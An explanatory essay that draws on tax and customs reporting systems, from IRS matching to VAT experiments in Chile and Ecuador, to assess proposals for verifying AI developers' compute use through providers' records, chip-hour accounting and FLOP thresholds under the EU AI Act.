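# What tax reporting systems teach about verifying AI compute and model activity

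## How reporting systems check what people declare, and what AI verification needs to know

A reporting system is a set of legal duties that gives an authority information about activities it cannot observe directly. Tax offices cannot watch every worker and shopkeeper, and customs officers cannot open every container, so both compare what people declare with records kept by others. Governments and researchers now want to do something similar for artificial intelligence. The most capable AI models take very large amounts of computing power ("compute") to build and run, and several recent proposals would have authorities check who uses that compute and for what. Such checks could draw on decades of results, good and bad, from tax and customs systems.

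### One taxpayer, two kinds of income

A cook in the United States might earn a salary at a restaurant and also cater weddings for cash. Each year she lists her income on a tax return, which is a self-report, a statement a party makes about its own activity. The restaurant sends a form with her wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. That form is a third-party report, a statement about her activity from someone else who observes it. The restaurant is a reporting entity because the law requires it to send the form. No third party reports her catering income to the IRS.

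Matching means comparing two records of the same activity to find disagreements. The IRS first does this by computer, and an examiner then reviews the returns where the figures differ, according to the agency's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*. If the difference remains, the cook gets a notice with the two amounts, the employer's name and a proposed change to her tax. She has 30 days to accept the change or explain in writing why she disagrees, since the restaurant may have made the mistake. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the agency closed 987,460 of these cases in fiscal 2025, about twice its number of audits. It also closed 592,773 cases in which it used third-party reports to prepare a return for someone who had not filed one.

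Checking her return can mean checking its correctness or its completeness. Correctness is whether what she declared is true, such as the amount the restaurant paid her. Completeness is whether she declared everything she should have, including the weddings. Matching checks wages well, and it catches some omissions, because a second employer's form would reveal a job she left out. But it can't catch income that nobody else reports. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Americans report their wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income that has little or no outside reporting. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people legally owe and the tax they pay.

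Nuclear inspectors also check both correctness and completeness. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which must verify that their declarations are correct and complete under its standard agreements (IAEA, 2013). Completeness is much harder to verify. For 2024 the agency could conclude that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61 states, which had accepted the same extra inspection powers, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, because it was still looking for undeclared material.

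*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides AI verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are, and rule out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

### Four systems

Under third-party reporting, employers, banks, brokers and payment companies report on their workers and customers to the tax authority, which compares the reports with tax returns. The US Internal Revenue Service received almost 4.6 billion such reports in fiscal 2024 (IRS, 2025).

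Automatic exchange of account information extends third-party reporting across borders. A bank identifies customers who are tax residents of another country and reports their balances and income to its own tax authority. Once a year, without waiting for a request, that authority sends the data to the customers' home countries, where officials can compare them with the customers' tax returns.

A beneficial-ownership register lists the natural person who ultimately owns or controls each company. Usually the company itself reports the name to a government registrar. These systems are weak at comparing entries with other sources. Some countries require banks to alert the registrar when an entry conflicts with what they have found out about the same customer. Elsewhere, an entry may stay on the register for years with no other record to check it against.

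In a customs declaration, an importer or its broker states what a shipment contains, what it is worth and where it came from. Officers compare the declaration with invoices and transport papers, and open a small share of shipments. The exporter also declares the shipment to customs in the country of departure. The two countries' records of the same trade are called mirror data. A gap between them can be a sign of smuggling or false values, but shipping costs and time in transit also cause gaps.

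### From the chip factory to the model

AI developers use compute for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can usually do both. Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 40 million years to do that many.

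FLOP measures how much computation has been done, while US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, to measure how powerful a chip is. TPP is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. An inspector can learn from TPP what a chip could do, but not how it has been used.

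Chip designers such as Nvidia know their customers and orders but usually own no factories. The manufacturers they hire know how many chips they make for each designer. Very few companies can do this work. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Packaging and testing firms then finish the chips. These companies could give an authority a good count of new chips, and US export rules already rely on them. The rules presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre products unless the manufacturer or packaging firm shows otherwise. A rule of November 2026 left them fewer ways to do this when the chip's designer lacks approved status, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

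Server makers, which build the chips into machines, know whom they sold to and where the machines went, but they can't see later resales. The operator of the data centre that houses the servers can see how many racks are there and how much electricity they draw. It may know little else, since some operators only rent out the space.

The compute provider, a firm that owns AI chips and rents out their use, sees far more. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), billing records and basic technical measurements, most of which providers already hold, would probably let a provider tell a large training run from inference and add up each customer's compute use. The provider could not tell what data the customer used for training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer shared its code and data.

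Only the developer sees all of its compute and model activity. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every AI company log all its compute in hours of chip time, with details such as the chip type, the user, the model and the kind of work. This log would be a self-report. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

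The model at the end of the chain is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that researchers cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings. This is one reason so many proposals focus on chips, which are physical, countable and hard to copy.

Along this chain, the firms that are most independent of the developer know least about what it does. TSMC has no obvious reason to hide a customer's training run but could not recognise one. The compute provider is therefore the natural counterpart of the cook's employer. But some leading AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with compute providers. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a company could not escape them by declining to call itself a customer. That would close the loophole, but when a company's cloud division reports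 on its research division, the result is still close to a self-report.

### What people want to verify

Much of the work on AI verification concerns large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one country could check that another is not conducting a run above an agreed size. Inspectors would locate AI chips by tracking them through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. They would rule out sites that could not support such a run and check the rest through "compute accounting". The data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would confirm the entries, perhaps by re-running some of the work. The chip time left unaccounted for should be too short for a violation.

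A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 7 million of them, the unexplained 200,000 could yield at most about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Inspectors can use this subtraction to check whether the site's declaration is complete, but only if they know about all the chips. Tax inspectors have no such check on the cook, because nobody knows in advance how much she could have earned. Fourteen such sites could also pool their unexplained chip-hours to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to cheat might well spread a run across many places.

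The United States already regulates chip exports partly according to who will rent the compute. Export controls are much less effective if a company in an embargoed country can rent the same chips abroad, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as the reason for its new rule, referring to data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). Since 19 November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, roughly 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing who owns the customer and where it has its headquarters. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require firms to establish who their customers are, and who is behind them, before and during service.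 Banks have long had such duties, and Heim and colleagues take them as a model for compute providers, which are far fewer in number than banks.

The hardest thing to verify is a state's compliance with an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training, and they make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe ways to turn AI commitments into claims that another country can check, but say that some of these mechanisms are less mature than others. Unlike the cook, a state also has legal power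 over the companies that would be reporting on it.

### The argument from tax to compute

Advocates of compute reporting often point to older systems. Heim and colleagues and the UN Scientific Advisory Board both cite banks that verify identities and airlines that check passengers. Whether such precedents support compute reporting depends on what makes a reporting system work, and six conditions seem to matter:

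1. Someone independent observes the activity, as the restaurant observes the cook's work.
2. The activity leaves a trace that an authority can count. A payroll does this, and cash in an envelope mostly does not.
3. The trace leads to a real person or firm and does not stop at a shell company or a false name.
4. Separate records of the activity meet and somebody compares them, across borders where necessary.
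5. Refusing to take part costs something. If the cook ignores the notice, the IRS moves to a formal claim for the tax.
6. The authority acts on the data and keeps it safe. This is less automatic than it sounds: the IRS received more than 5 billion third-party reports in 2022, yet no office was responsible for coordinating their use, as the US Congress's audit agency found in GAO's *Tax Enforcement*.

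The argument by analogy is that tax and customs systems succeed where these conditions hold and fail where one is missing, and that compute reporting could work too because it could meet the same conditions. But the conditions may not explain why the older systems succeeded or failed, or compute reporting may meet only some of them. For example, chips look easier to count than income, but an independent observer looks harder to find.

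Tax collection and AI verification also have different standards for success. The IRS (2024) projected that Americans paid about 85 percent of their 2022 taxes on time, leaving a gap of $696 billion, and it expected late payments and enforcement to recover only about $90 billion. (The projection relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, so the true figure could be somewhat different.) A government can tolerate this gap because unpaid taxes don't reduce the value of the taxes it collects, but a limit on dangerous training runs might fail through a single large run that nobody noticed. Evidence that reporting raises tax compliance on average is therefore weak evidence that it would catch one determined violator. However, only a small number of organisations can assemble the thousands of chips that a large run takes, so an authority could examine each of them far more closely than the IRS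 can examine individual taxpayers.

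## Third-party reports and who could supply them for compute

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's 1972 model treats tax evasion as a gamble in which the taxpayer weighs the tax she would save against the chance of being caught and the penalty she would then pay. Most economic work on evasion still starts from this model, and simple arithmetic with it shows why a matched third-party report deters much better than an occasional audit.

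### When evasion pays

Let p be the probability of detection and θ the penalty per unit of tax evaded, so that θ = 0.2 means a fine of 20 cents on top of each unpaid dollar. (Allingham and Sandmo attached the penalty to the hidden income. Later economists usually attach it to the tax, which is how US penalties work.) Suppose a taxpayer hides income on which she owes one dollar. If nobody notices, she keeps the dollar. If the authority notices, she pays the dollar after all, plus θ. On average she gains 1 − p(1 + θ), so evasion pays when

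p < 1/(1 + θ).

US law sets a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax for carelessness or a substantial understatement, and 75 percent for fraud. Evasion therefore saves money on average if the chance of detection is below 83 percent under the 20 percent penalty, or below 57 percent under the 75 percent penalty.

Suppose the cook leaves out enough income to save $1,000 in tax. The IRS audits well under 1 percent of individual returns a year, so half a percent is a reasonable estimate of her chance of being audited. If the restaurant has also reported the wages, assume a 95 percent chance that the IRS finds the mismatch and acts on it.

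| Average result of hiding $1,000 of tax | 20% penalty | 75% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rare audit (p = 0.5%) | gain of $994 | gain of $991 |
| Matched report (p = 95%) | loss of $140 | loss of $663 |
| Break-even p | 83% | 57% |

When audits are rare, nearly quadrupling the penalty reduces the cook's expected gain from hiding income by about three dollars. If her employer reports her wages, hiding them has an expected loss at either penalty. The 95 percent figure is an assumption, though, and it covers both the computer match and the follow-up. If the IRS pursued 70 percent of mismatches, hiding wages would be profitable again at the 20 percent penalty.

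With the audit rate as p, the model predicts far more evasion than rich countries have. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, attribute the difference to information, while other economists have attributed it to social norms, patriotism or guilt. Employers, banks and pension funds report most income in rich countries to the tax authority, so the audit rate is the wrong value of p for most taxpayers.

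### Unwilling or unable

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that tested the two explanations against each other. From a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, tax officers thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, the researchers randomly assigned letters to people in both groups, some warning that an audit was certain and others that there was a 50 percent chance of one.

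The audits found that Danes had hidden about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and roughly 40 percent of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, so overall evasion was small. If honesty were the reason, people should have been about as honest about both kinds of income. The letters and earlier audits also led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Inability to evade explains these results much better than unwillingness does. The true difference between the two evasion rates is probably larger, because auditors are less likely to find income that left no record.

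The IRS also has estimates, based on US tax returns from 2014 to 2016, for income that falls between the cook's wages and her catering. People misreported 6 percent of income with substantial third-party reporting but no withholding, and 15 percent of income with some reporting. Wages have both substantial reporting and withholding, which means that the employer sends part of each pay cheque straight to the tax authority. People misreported only 1 percent of such income, according to *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* by CRFB, a budget watchdog in Washington. The rate for income with little or no reporting seems stable, at 55 percent in these estimates and 56 percent in a 2012 IRS study that Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite.

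Individuals' underreporting of income cost the government a projected $381 billion in tax in 2022, the newest year available. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounted for $179 billion of that, or 47 percent, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The IRS has delayed an update planned for autumn 2025, as Johnson explains, so there is no official measure yet of how recent staff cuts have affected compliance.

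The American figures don't isolate the effect of third-party reports. Withholding also raises compliance, since a worker whose tax has already gone to the government has less to gain from a false return. People who like taking risks may also be more likely to become self-employed, and they might cheat more under any system. The Danish experiment partly addresses this problem because the researchers assigned the letters at random, but nobody randomly assigned the third-party reports.

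### Buyers and sellers in Chile

Chile offers a sharper test because its value added tax (VAT) makes each firm keep records that can be used to check its trading partners. A firm pays 19 percent on its sales minus its purchases. If a mill sells 1,000 pesos of flour to a bakery, the mill owes 190 pesos on the sale, and the bakery can deduct 190 pesos from its own tax bill if it has the receipt. If they leave the sale off the books, the mill saves 190 pesos and the bakery loses 190, so together they gain nothing. The mill would like to record a low price and the bakery a high one.

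This opposition of interests ends at the sale to the consumer. Someone buying a loaf can't deduct anything, so they have no tax reason to ask for a receipt. The opposition can also weaken earlier in the supply chain, because a bakery that hides its sales to consumers has less use for receipts from the mill.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, ran two experiments with the Chilean tax authority. In the larger one, the authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,600 other firms received no letter. The median VAT payment of the warned firms rose by about 12 percent relative to the firms that got no letter, then fell back over 15 months. Smaller groups got letters that praised Chilean tax morale or described the authority's website, and their payments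 did not jump, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the increase.

Pomeranz then looked at firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The letter increased the share of firms declaring more consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The likely explanation is that the buyers' records had already deterred most of the cheating on sales to other firms. An auditor can catch a hidden sale more easily when the buyer has a record of it, so if firms had been cheating equally on both kinds of sale, the letter should have increased declared sales to other firms more.

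Sales to consumers differ from sales to firms in other ways, so the second experiment tested the mechanism directly. The authority suspected 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms of evasion and warned a random half of them about a coming audit. Because of delays and a large earthquake, it audited only about 27 percent of the firms, and it identified 2,829 trading partners from their books. Among the suppliers of warned firms, the share paying more VAT than a year earlier rose by about 4.3 percentage points. Their customers' payments did not change significantly. This fits the tax's design, because a firm expecting an audit wants receipts for what it buys, and each receipt exposes a supplier.

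Most Chilean firms kept these records in handwritten books that officials saw only during an audit, rather than sending them to the tax authority. The records still deterred evasion, but among the suspected firms they seem to have had little effect until the authority threatened to look at them. For compute, a duty to keep records is easier to introduce than a duty to send them all in, and the evidence from Chile suggests it could work as long as inspectors sometimes visit to read them.

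### Why large employers rarely help their staff cheat

Unlike the mill and the bakery, whose interests are opposed, an employer and its staff could report lower wages than the firm pays and share the tax they save. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven and colleagues show that if all employees could commit to staying silent, the firm would report no wages and nobody would pay tax. They attribute the success of third-party reporting to the number of people who know the true wages.

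A large firm needs accurate payroll records to function, and many employees see them. Any one of those people might reveal the truth, because of a quarrel with the boss, a bad conscience or a plain mistake. Let ε be the probability that a given employee does so and N the number of employees who know. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of them reveals the truth is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

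If 500 people know about the cheating and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. For a family business of five, it is about 5 percent. This probability is p in the deterrence formula. At a 1 percent chance per person, it passes the 83 percent break-even point once 179 people know, and the 57 percent point once 85 do. A big employer would therefore lose by cheating even if the authority never audited anyone at random.

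Governments can raise the odds further with financial incentives. The US pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of the revenue it recovers in large cases. Japan lets laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, and each such claim alerts officials to the employer's evasion.

Some evidence supports the theory. Random audits in Denmark detected less evasion at firms with more employees. Pomeranz found that small Chilean firms reacted more strongly to the audit letters, which fits the theory. But small firms make more of their sales to consumers, and by her cautious estimate this accounted for almost two-thirds of the difference. Firm size may therefore be partly a proxy for how many of a firm's sales someone else records.

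The theory assumes that everyone in the firm knows both the true figures and the reported ones. Kleven and colleagues also consider a firm where each employee knows only his or her own pay. That firm does best by hiding the pay of a few of its highest earners, since only they could reveal it. With the numbers above, it would hide the pay of at most 178 people, a small share of the payroll in a company of 100,000. Illegal tax shelters work in a similar way, because only a few accountants understand them. This exception matters a great deal for AI because a forbidden training run might also be a single project that only a small team knows about.

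### Compute providers as record keepers

Compute providers are the nearest thing AI developers have to the cook's employer. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for these providers, two of which concern information. As record keepers, they would store high-level data on who their customers are and how much compute each one uses. As verifiers, they would check some of what customers say, such as a developer's claim to be below a reporting threshold. The other two roles are protecting AI systems from theft and cutting off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that governments now depend largely on AI companies' self-reports, which may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure information grow.

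The United States took a step toward third-party reporting on compute with Executive Order 14110 of 2023. It told the Department of Commerce to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers using compute on the same scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

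Providers already keep much of the record because they need it to bill customers. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days. The bill has to cover 21.6 million chip-hours, or about $43 million at $2 an hour. At full speed those chips could do about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of that, which is still well above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. So an ordinary invoice is enough to show, without access to the customer's code or data, that the customer could have trained a model above the threshold. To judge whether it did, the provider would also need technical measurements, and Heim and colleagues add that researchers still have to make such methods robust against customers who try to disguise their work.

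Cloud bills are accurate partly because the provider wants payment for every hour and the customer will dispute hours it didn't use. The buyer and seller in the flour sale also have opposing interests, but the bakery needs the receipt to claim its tax deduction, so it wants the sale reported. A cloud customer and its provider only disagree about the invoice, and neither gains anything by telling a regulator about a training run.

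A regulator could create that missing conflict of interest. If each provider had to account for all the chip-hours it owned, as in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, any hours it left out of a customer's report would show up as unexplained hours in its own accounts. The provider would therefore want to report those hours under the customer's name, just as the bakery wants its receipt. It could still invent other customers or claim that the chips were idle, but it would then be lying about its own business to protect the customer.

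Penalties need more thought for compute than for tax. If a hidden run is worth G to the cheater, the fine is F, and detection wipes out the gain, cheating pays when the chance of detection is below G/(G + F). Tax penalties grow with the amount evaded, so this threshold stays the same however much a taxpayer hides. With a fixed fine, the threshold rises with the gain. A developer that expects $5 billion from a hidden run and faces a $500 million fine would cheat unless the chance of detection was above 91 percent. If the authority finds out only after the developer has the finished model, the developer may keep the gain, and then the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

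### Renting, partnership and ownership

How well a provider's report would work depends on the provider's relationship to the developer. The easiest case is a developer that rents from a cloud company with no stake in the developer's success beyond the fees it collects. Like the restaurant that employs the cook, the cloud company observes the activity and keeps records for its own reasons.

A cloud company may be reluctant to report if its customers can move to a foreign competitor that doesn't, and Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Hundreds of people at the company may know that one customer is using a whole data center hall, but perhaps only a handful in the compliance department know what the company told the government. Someone would need to know both to expose a false report. US employers have to give each worker a copy of the wage report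 they send to the IRS. If cloud companies had to give each customer a similar copy, the customer's staff could at least notice if the figures were wrong.

Matters get harder if the provider has invested in the developer. The close partnerships that Heim and colleagues listed in 2024 included OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and all three cloud companies had also put billions of dollars into their partners. Suppose that a hidden run is worth $5 billion to a developer and that its provider owns a quarter of the company. The provider's share of the gain is $1.25 billion. An unrelated provider would risk at most its $43 million in fees by reporting the run. If the fine for a false report is $500 million, an 8 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the unrelated provider, while the investor needs a chance of 71 percent. (These sums are invented, but the ratio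 would be large for most plausible ones.)

The investor's reports can still be useful. Employers share an interest with their staff too, but wage reporting works very well because so many people know what was paid and the firm can't run without the records. A big cloud company's records of compute use have both features. Some developers also rent from two rival clouds, so neither cloud can hide all of their use. But an authority should probably ask a provider that has invested in a developer for chip-hours rather than dollars. Part of the investment can come back to the investor as payment for compute or take the form of free credits, and the invoice price is then a poor measure of how much compute the developer used.

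A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report its usage. Heim and colleagues mention Meta as a company that mainly supplies its own compute. In tax terms such a developer is self-employed, and it holds the only record of its activity.

The high evasion rates for self-reported income may not carry over to such a developer. The cook caters alone, but a company with its own data centres has thousands of employees and needs an accurate log of who used which chips, since its research teams compete for them. In both respects it is more like a large corporation that reports its own profits. Johnson reports that corporate tax made up $50 billion of the 2022 tax gap, compared with $514 billion for individual income tax. Kleven and colleagues expect large firms to cheat through schemes that few insiders understand. By the same reasoning, an AI company would probably declare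 its everyday compute honestly and, if it hid anything, hide one closely guarded project.

Without an outside record, the probability of detection, p, depends on inspections. The Danish letters are encouraging because the prospect of an audit raised self-reported income. So few companies can do the largest runs that a regulator could inspect all of them every year.

### Chip makers, power companies and employees

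Other outsiders have some information about an in-house developer's activity. Chip makers have little reason to understate their sales to it, since they also report sales to their shareholders, and their records show the most computation the buyer could do with those chips. But that maximum is high, since 10,000 H100s running at full speed for a year could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for some thirty runs of 10²⁵. Similarly, a tax inspector who knows only how much flour a bakery bought can work out the most bread it could have sold, but not how much it did sell or to whom.

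Chip makers aren't always independent of AI developers either. Nvidia has invested in several of them, and Google designs its own AI chips, so an outside count of Google's chips would have to come from the factories that make them. Counts also go out of date when a buyer resells chips or lends them to a partner.

Power companies are more detached. A utility bills for electricity, keeps the meter readings for years and usually has no stake in any AI company. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Meter readings could therefore contradict a developer that claims its chips were idle. They are much less use for telling a forbidden training run from a busy month of answering users' questions, and a data centre with its own gas turbines may not have a utility meter that covers them. (Whether one state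 could use power data to find another's hidden data centres is a separate problem.)

Employees are the only informants who know what a run is for. If 300 people know about a hidden run and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of disclosure is about 95 percent. Both the 1 percent figure and the assumption that people decide independently look doubtful for AI companies, because many employees own shares whose value depends on the project's success, and people who work on the same project often share beliefs about it. If the chance per person is 0.1 percent, 300 insiders give only a 26 percent chance of disclosure. The company can also divide the work so that few people see the whole. With ten insiders at 1 percent each, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, the number of people who know will shrink even if no one plans it.

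Rewarding informants would help. The American tax scheme pays them from the unpaid tax it recovers, but a hidden training run produces no unpaid tax, so a regulator would have to pay them out of fines. The regulator could also require developers to show everyone who works on a large run what they have declared about it, so that more of the people who know its real size could recognise a false report.

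## What is counted, and what the count misses

Suppose the cook starts taking card payments for her weddings, and the card company reports them to the IRS. She can no longer leave those sales off her return. But she owes tax on her profit, and nobody reports what she spends on food and petrol, so she could declare every card payment and then overstate her costs. A report helps verify only the line of the return that it covers. Economists have measured, first in Ecuador and then in the United States, how much of the benefit of such reports taxpayers cancel out by changing other lines.

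### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

Ecuadorian firms that file for VAT list how much they bought from each supplier. The tax authority can add up what a firm's customers say they bought from it to work out a minimum for its revenue. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies the first large-scale use of these figures. In 2011 and 2012 the authority e-mailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue on a past corporate tax return than other parties had reported, and asked them to correct the return. The first round, about returns for 2008, mentioned a gap without giving its size. The later rounds, about returns for 2009 and 2010, stated the authority's figure for the firm's revenue.

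Only 11 to 19 percent of firms filed a correction, depending on the round. Some of the rest never saw the e-mail, but many probably guessed that nothing would happen to them if they ignored it. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring the request only if an official had delivered it in person, and in-person delivery cost too much.

When the notice stated a figure, the firms that raised their declared revenue came close to matching it, adding 93 cents for every dollar of the gap. When the notice gave no figure, they added 36 cents. They also added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of extra revenue. An example notice in the paper shows a gap of $64,800. By these averages, a firm that received it would declare about $60,000 more revenue and $58,000 more costs, raising its taxable profit by only about $2,400.

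Carrillo and colleagues doubt that these firms had simply forgotten a batch of transactions and honestly added both the sales and the costs. Among the notified firms, 28 percent had originally declared no revenue, and the new costs went most often under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check. Still, some of the new costs may have been real. About a quarter of all Ecuadorian returns claimed lower costs than suppliers had reported. This makes sense if firms expect a low profit margin to trigger an audit, because a firm can hide sales and costs together and still show a normal margin. When the authority finds the hidden sales, the firm can claim the real costs it had left out. The authority couldn't tell real costs from false ones without a full audit, and third-party reports are supposed to save it that expense.

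The study compared each firm's return before and after the notice, without a randomly chosen control group. This seems safe enough because firms that got no notice hardly ever changed old returns. However, the comparison can't show whether the notices made firms more honest in later years.

### Card payments in the United States

American card processors, and payment networks such as PayPal, have reported businesses' gross receipts to the IRS on Form 1099-K since 2011. Small sellers on the payment networks were exempt, under a threshold that Congress later lowered and then restored. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) studied the form's effect using the tax returns of all US sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012, about 23 million a year, of whom roughly a million received the form. The total net income that sole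 proprietors declared did not jump when the form was introduced.

The form should matter most to a business that had been declaring less than its card sales. Such a business would now declare just enough to cover the amount on the form, so Slemrod and colleagues looked at businesses whose declared receipts equalled or slightly exceeded that amount. About one in ten businesses were within 5 percent of it. The researchers compared this group's growth with that of businesses whose card payments were less than half of their declared receipts, allowing for differences in growth before 2011.

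Because of the form, up to 30 percent of taxpayers in this sensitive group declared business income for the first time. Those who already declared some reported up to 24 percent more receipts and up to 13 percent more expenses. The extra expenses were mostly listed under "Other Expenses", and Slemrod and colleagues conclude that they largely offset the extra receipts. The two percentages have different bases, though, so they don't give a ratio like Ecuador's 96 cents. The researchers had no audit data, so they couldn't tell how many of the expenses were false.

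The study defines the sensitive group partly by what businesses declared after the change, which can bias the comparison. The same comparison on earlier years showed only small differences, so the bias is probably small. The result for first-time filers is more encouraging, because even a report that adds little to declared profit can improve completeness by revealing a business the authority did not know about.

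The AI equivalent of card receipts would be chip-hours, since a compute provider can report how many a customer bought. Nobody outside the developer routinely records what those hours were used for.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A developer or regulator can estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

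Suppose 20,000 H100s train a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 35 percent of their peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is

20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or five times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

An outsider can check most of this. The provider's bill gives the number of chips and the time, and Nvidia publishes the peak speed. The share of peak speed the chips achieved is harder to check, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and how long they wait depends on the developer's code. The run would total 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 percent of peak and 7.7 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. So if a provider knows that all the chips were training, it can estimate the total from its bill to within a factor of two.

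Number format can add another factor of two. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count operations in every format equally. The same chips running for the same time can therefore perform twice the FLOP. TPP would not change, because it multiplies speed by bit length.

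The guidelines also accept a second method, which starts from the model and ignores the chips. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works backwards through the model to correct it. For many language models, then,

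FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 22 trillion training tokens would need about 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the estimate for the 20,000 chips. If the developer had declared only 10 trillion tokens, the result would be less than half that, and a regulator could ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. This comparison should catch mistakes and careless lies. But the developer supplies the figures for both methods. Regulators would be matching separate records only if the chip count and the time came from someone else, such as the provider.

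### What the laws ask developers to report

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that the EU kept this threshold when it amended the AI Act in 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, which is reasonable because they have to reserve the chips well in advance. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it.

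The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30 percent. A developer whose best estimate is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore, in good faith, not send a notification for a run that used slightly more than 10²⁵, although the guidelines also tell it to keep checking its actual use.

A total like this is hard to check. Erben and colleagues wanted the notification to include the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the expected share of peak speed and the basic design of the model. A regulator could then redo the calculation and compare the inputs with a provider's records. They also suggested a fuller report after training ends, because a developer can't say much about a model's risks before training it.

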